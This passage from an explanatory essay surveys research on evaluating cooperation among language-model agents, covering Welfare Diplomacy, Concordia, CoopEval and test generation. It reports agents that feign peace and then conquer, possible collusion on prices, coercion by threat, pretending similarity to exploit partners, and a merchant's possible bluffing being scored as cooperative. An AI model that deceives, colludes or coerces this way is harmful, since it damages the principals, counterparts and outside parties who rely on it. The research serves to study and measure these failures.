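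High welfare among copies of one model could also mean that the model is naive. To find out, the researchers built an exploiter that begins as an ordinary GPT-4 player. Once the other players have ten or fewer units, or after three years, a program trained by reinforcement learning on standard Diplomacy takes over and starts conquering. When the exploiter holds more than ten centres, or only two years remain, GPT-4 returns to disband the army and collect points. With one exploiter in the game, the score is

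exploitability = exploiter's points per year − the same country's points per year in ordinary play

for whichever of five tested countries has the largest difference.

A single exploiter could profit at the other agents' expense. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but had to share it, so exploitability by this measure was lower. The exploited agents kept disarming next to openly aggressive neighbours, failed to organise a joint defence, and continued to attribute peaceful motives to their attackers. Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous". The measured gains are a minimum because a better exploiter might take more. They are also imprecise because each exploiter or pair played only one game against each model.

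These agents maintain high welfare only as long as nobody exploits them. A principal could earn more by switching to the exploiter, and the other principals would then have reason to do the same. When all seven players used the exploiter, Nash welfare was lower than among ordinary GPT-4 players. Unlike the players in the theorem, GPT-4's agents did not deter anyone from departing from the peaceful plan.

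Welfare Diplomacy reports exploitability next to welfare, which at least makes this weakness visible. A later project at New York University planned to use the game to develop an agent that quickly adapts to unknown partners, forms stable coalitions with high welfare and withstands exploitative strategies, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which gave the project about $151,000.

### When fair agents disagree about fairness

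Agents may fail to cooperate even if none of them is trying to exploit the others. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) considered principals who train their agents separately and let them meet only afterward. Each principal has a reasonable idea of fairness, but these ideas may differ. Self-play can't reveal this problem, because copies of one agent share the same idea of fairness.

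Suppose two companies' agents have to agree on one of two joint projects, or toss a coin between them. If they can't agree, both get nothing.

| Choice | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Project 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Project 1 has the highest total surplus, project 2 has the highest egalitarian welfare, and the coin toss has the highest Nash welfare. If the agents choose project 1 with probability *p*, A gets 2 + 2*p* on average and B gets 2 − *p*, and Nash welfare, the product of the two, is largest at *p* = 1/2. All three standards are impartial, since swapping A and B would not change the result. But if A's agent insists on the largest total and B's agent insists on equality, they get the worst outcome by every standard.

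Stastny and colleagues observed such failures among small learning agents, much simpler than language models. Agents trained separately still cooperated when they met in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate. In games with several efficient outcomes that favoured different players, pairs of separately trained agents did slightly worse if they shared a standard of fairness and much worse if they didn't. In one game, some agents mistook a counterpart's attempt to correct an unequal outcome for cheating and punished it.

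The proposed remedy is an agent with a list of several acceptable standards. If its counterpart seems to follow a different impartial standard, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits no acceptable standard. In the simpler of the two bargaining games, the agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common.

This flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either the largest total or equality will end up with equality against an agent that accepts only equality. In the example, B's principal gets 2 from project 2 but only 1 from project 1, so it benefits from an agent that sincerely regards equality as the only fair standard. Stastny and colleagues regard this conflict between being robust and being hard to exploit as fundamental.

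Designers of a benchmark with a joint score face the same choice of standard. If the benchmark reports only total surplus, agents that agree on project 2 lose a fifth of the possible score, although they have done nothing uncooperative. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by scoring each outcome by whichever of the experiment's welfare functions rates it most favourably. If those functions included total surplus and egalitarian welfare, either project would earn full marks and failing to agree would earn nothing. But an agent that always gave in to its counterpart's idea of fairness would also earn full marks.

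### The Concordia contest

In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest in which agents had to cooperate with partners they had never met. The foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to pursue its own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", in many settings and with many kinds of partner. Under this definition, an agent that helps everyone else but fails at its own goals is not cooperatively intelligent.

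The contest used Concordia, a framework in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do and a language model decides what happens, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five types of scenario, two of which centre on negotiation. In one, two to four fruit merchants haggle over prices in several rounds. In the other, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must also keep their own villagers satisfied. In the remaining three, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, and reality-show contestants play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

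Each entry played in two modes. As a *resident*, it controlled most of the characters in a scenario, so the organisers could see whether it kept cooperating with a few outsiders present. As a *visitor*, it joined a group that mostly followed another strategy, and it did best by recognising and adopting any cooperative habits the group had. The entrants hadn't seen the final scenarios, so they couldn't tailor their agents to them.

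In Smith and colleagues' formal method, an agent's score depends on how many agents in a scenario cooperate. The contest ranked entries by their own returns, on the grounds that an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well. This reasoning is plausible for the strike, which fails if too few workers join, but less convincing for haggling, where a merchant can presumably increase its returns by getting a better price as well as by closing more deals.

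There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote the code around it. Entries averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is a scenario's lowest possible score and 1 is its highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for negotiation, persuasion, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

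In the final, the five best entries and the baseline played with one another. The entry that had ranked fourth came first, and the previous leader came last by Elo rating, a chess system that turns pairwise comparisons into scores. An agent's measured cooperativeness thus depended heavily on its partners. Ranking so few finalists against the agents they play with could also create the incentive for spite that Oesterheld describes.

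The low average is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because the contest used a single small model from 2024 that sometimes produced irrelevant output. Several entrants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so Smith and colleagues think overfitting may explain part of the result. The test included only 14 new scenarios.

### The difficulty of writing tests in bulk

More scenarios would help, but each one must have the incentives its author intended. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) used paid workers and a version of GPT-3 to write short stories based on simple games. A story about the Prisoner's Dilemma had to meet three conditions: both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and the defector gains at the other's expense.

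Both groups of writers found this hard. Chan and colleagues accepted only 58% of the workers' stories about the Prisoner's Dilemma, even after editing them. Reviewers accepted 34% of the model's stories for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 74% for a game about punishing broken agreements, and 29% for games about dividing a resource. The reviews were also unreliable, and in the worst case reviewers accepted 85% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories they should have rejected. Current models would probably write better stories, but anyone who generates tests in bulk would have to check the incentives carefully.

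The final collection has 786 stories. Among GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones tended to choose options that look cooperative, while size made little difference to the other models. Some of those choices are hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues struggled to write believable stories in which both players lose, so they changed the ultimatum game to let the proposer keep its share even if the other player refuses. Only the player who refuses loses anything, so joint gain is highest if that player accepts every offer, however small.

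### Changing the rules instead of the agents

Designers can also change the situation to give selfish agents a reason to cooperate, an approach that belongs to the planner perspective in the 2020 agenda. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this. The researchers instructed six models to maximise their own points in four games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

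In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each mechanism they tested can make cooperation pay:

- With **repetition**, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, for an average of five rounds. Against a player who cooperates until betrayed, cooperating throughout earns 10 points on average and defecting throughout earns 7.
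- With **reputation**, players change partners each round but can see how their new partner behaved before. An extended version also shows how earlier partners had behaved.
- With **mediation**, players can let a third party choose for them. It could cooperate if both delegate and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting.
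- With **contracts**, players can agree on payments in advance. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other does, and defecting earns 1.

The models proposed and voted on the terms of mediation and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues prove that any outcome all players strictly prefer to an equilibrium of the original game can become an equilibrium under mediation, contracts, repetition or the extended version of reputation. Where the game is repeated, the proof requires that another round be likely enough. It doesn't guarantee that agents will find such an equilibrium, and mutual defection remains possible. It also doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem on haggling, because players in these games know each other's payoffs.

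The table gives average scores across the four games, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens if models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

| Mechanism | Average | Lowest model | Highest model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
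| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 | not available |
| Reputation, extended | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.32 | not available |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Selection then removed GPT-4o and made the outcome slightly worse. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation, so a principal could use an agent that protects the principal's interests without reducing joint welfare. This is a stronger result than high welfare among credulous agents. However, these games are much simpler than Diplomacy, and each combination of models ran only three times.

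In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they state plainly how the incentives change. The reputation systems required agents to interpret a partner's history without a shared norm for interpreting it, and more history made the results worse. He stresses that the comparison covers only one or two versions of each mechanism. In related experiments, models cooperated more when told they were similar to their partner, but an arbitrary similarity score had about the same effect as a meaningful one. A dishonest agent might exploit this by pretending to be similar.

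### How an agent can raise a joint score in the wrong way

The simplest way is to give in, as Tom's agent would if it accepted any price up to €1,000. In self-play, such concessions also benefit a copy of the agent. Nash welfare discourages lopsided deals but doesn't rule them out. If Maria's agent sold the piano for €700 without delivery, she would gain €100 and Tom €300, so Nash welfare would be 100 × 300 = 30,000. That is three quarters of the maximum, although Maria would get only half of what an even split would give her.

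CoopEval's results for contracts also show how an average can hide who gains. The group averaged 0.80, but Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's score varied widely between games, but a principal choosing a model would want to see it as well as the group's average.

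An agent can neglect its principal's interests and still look cooperative. In one Concordia conversation, a merchant said she had paid two coins each for some apples, then offered them at 1.5 coins and later at 1.25, which would be a loss unless she was bluffing about her costs. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise the conversation, and its summary credited her with "cooperative intent". Reporting how much each principal gains compared with no deal, and how often that gain is negative, would expose this kind of cooperation.

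Joint scores can also reward collusion, such as the two piano dealers' agreement on a minimum price. If each sells one piano for €100 more than before, their joint gain rises by €200 and their customers lose €200. If the higher price also drives away a customer who would have bought at the old one, the total for dealers and customers falls. Welfare Diplomacy partly avoids this problem by including all seven players in the score, so two players who conquer the others lower it. But Europe's civilians have no score of their own, and Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that future work should find a measurable way to tell cooperation from collusion. Tewolde likewise wants evaluations to show who benefits and who is harmed, and plans to study whether mechanisms that help agents cooperate also help them collude or exploit weaker agents.

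Coercion is harder to detect, because a threat can succeed without being carried out. If one power in Welfare Diplomacy frightens another into handing over a centre without a fight, their gains might go from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4. The total stays at 10 and the product falls only from 25 to 24. The result could be the same if the second power gave up the centre freely, so telling the two cases apart requires examining how the agents reached the outcome.

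The Cooperative AI Foundation has granted 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, for a project planned for 2025 and 2026. The project aims to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities and to model the risks at different levels of capability. Because some of these capabilities are dual-use, a low score would not always be a good sign. A negotiation benchmark would also have to record how often an agent uses threats, and whether it still does so when an honest offer would work.
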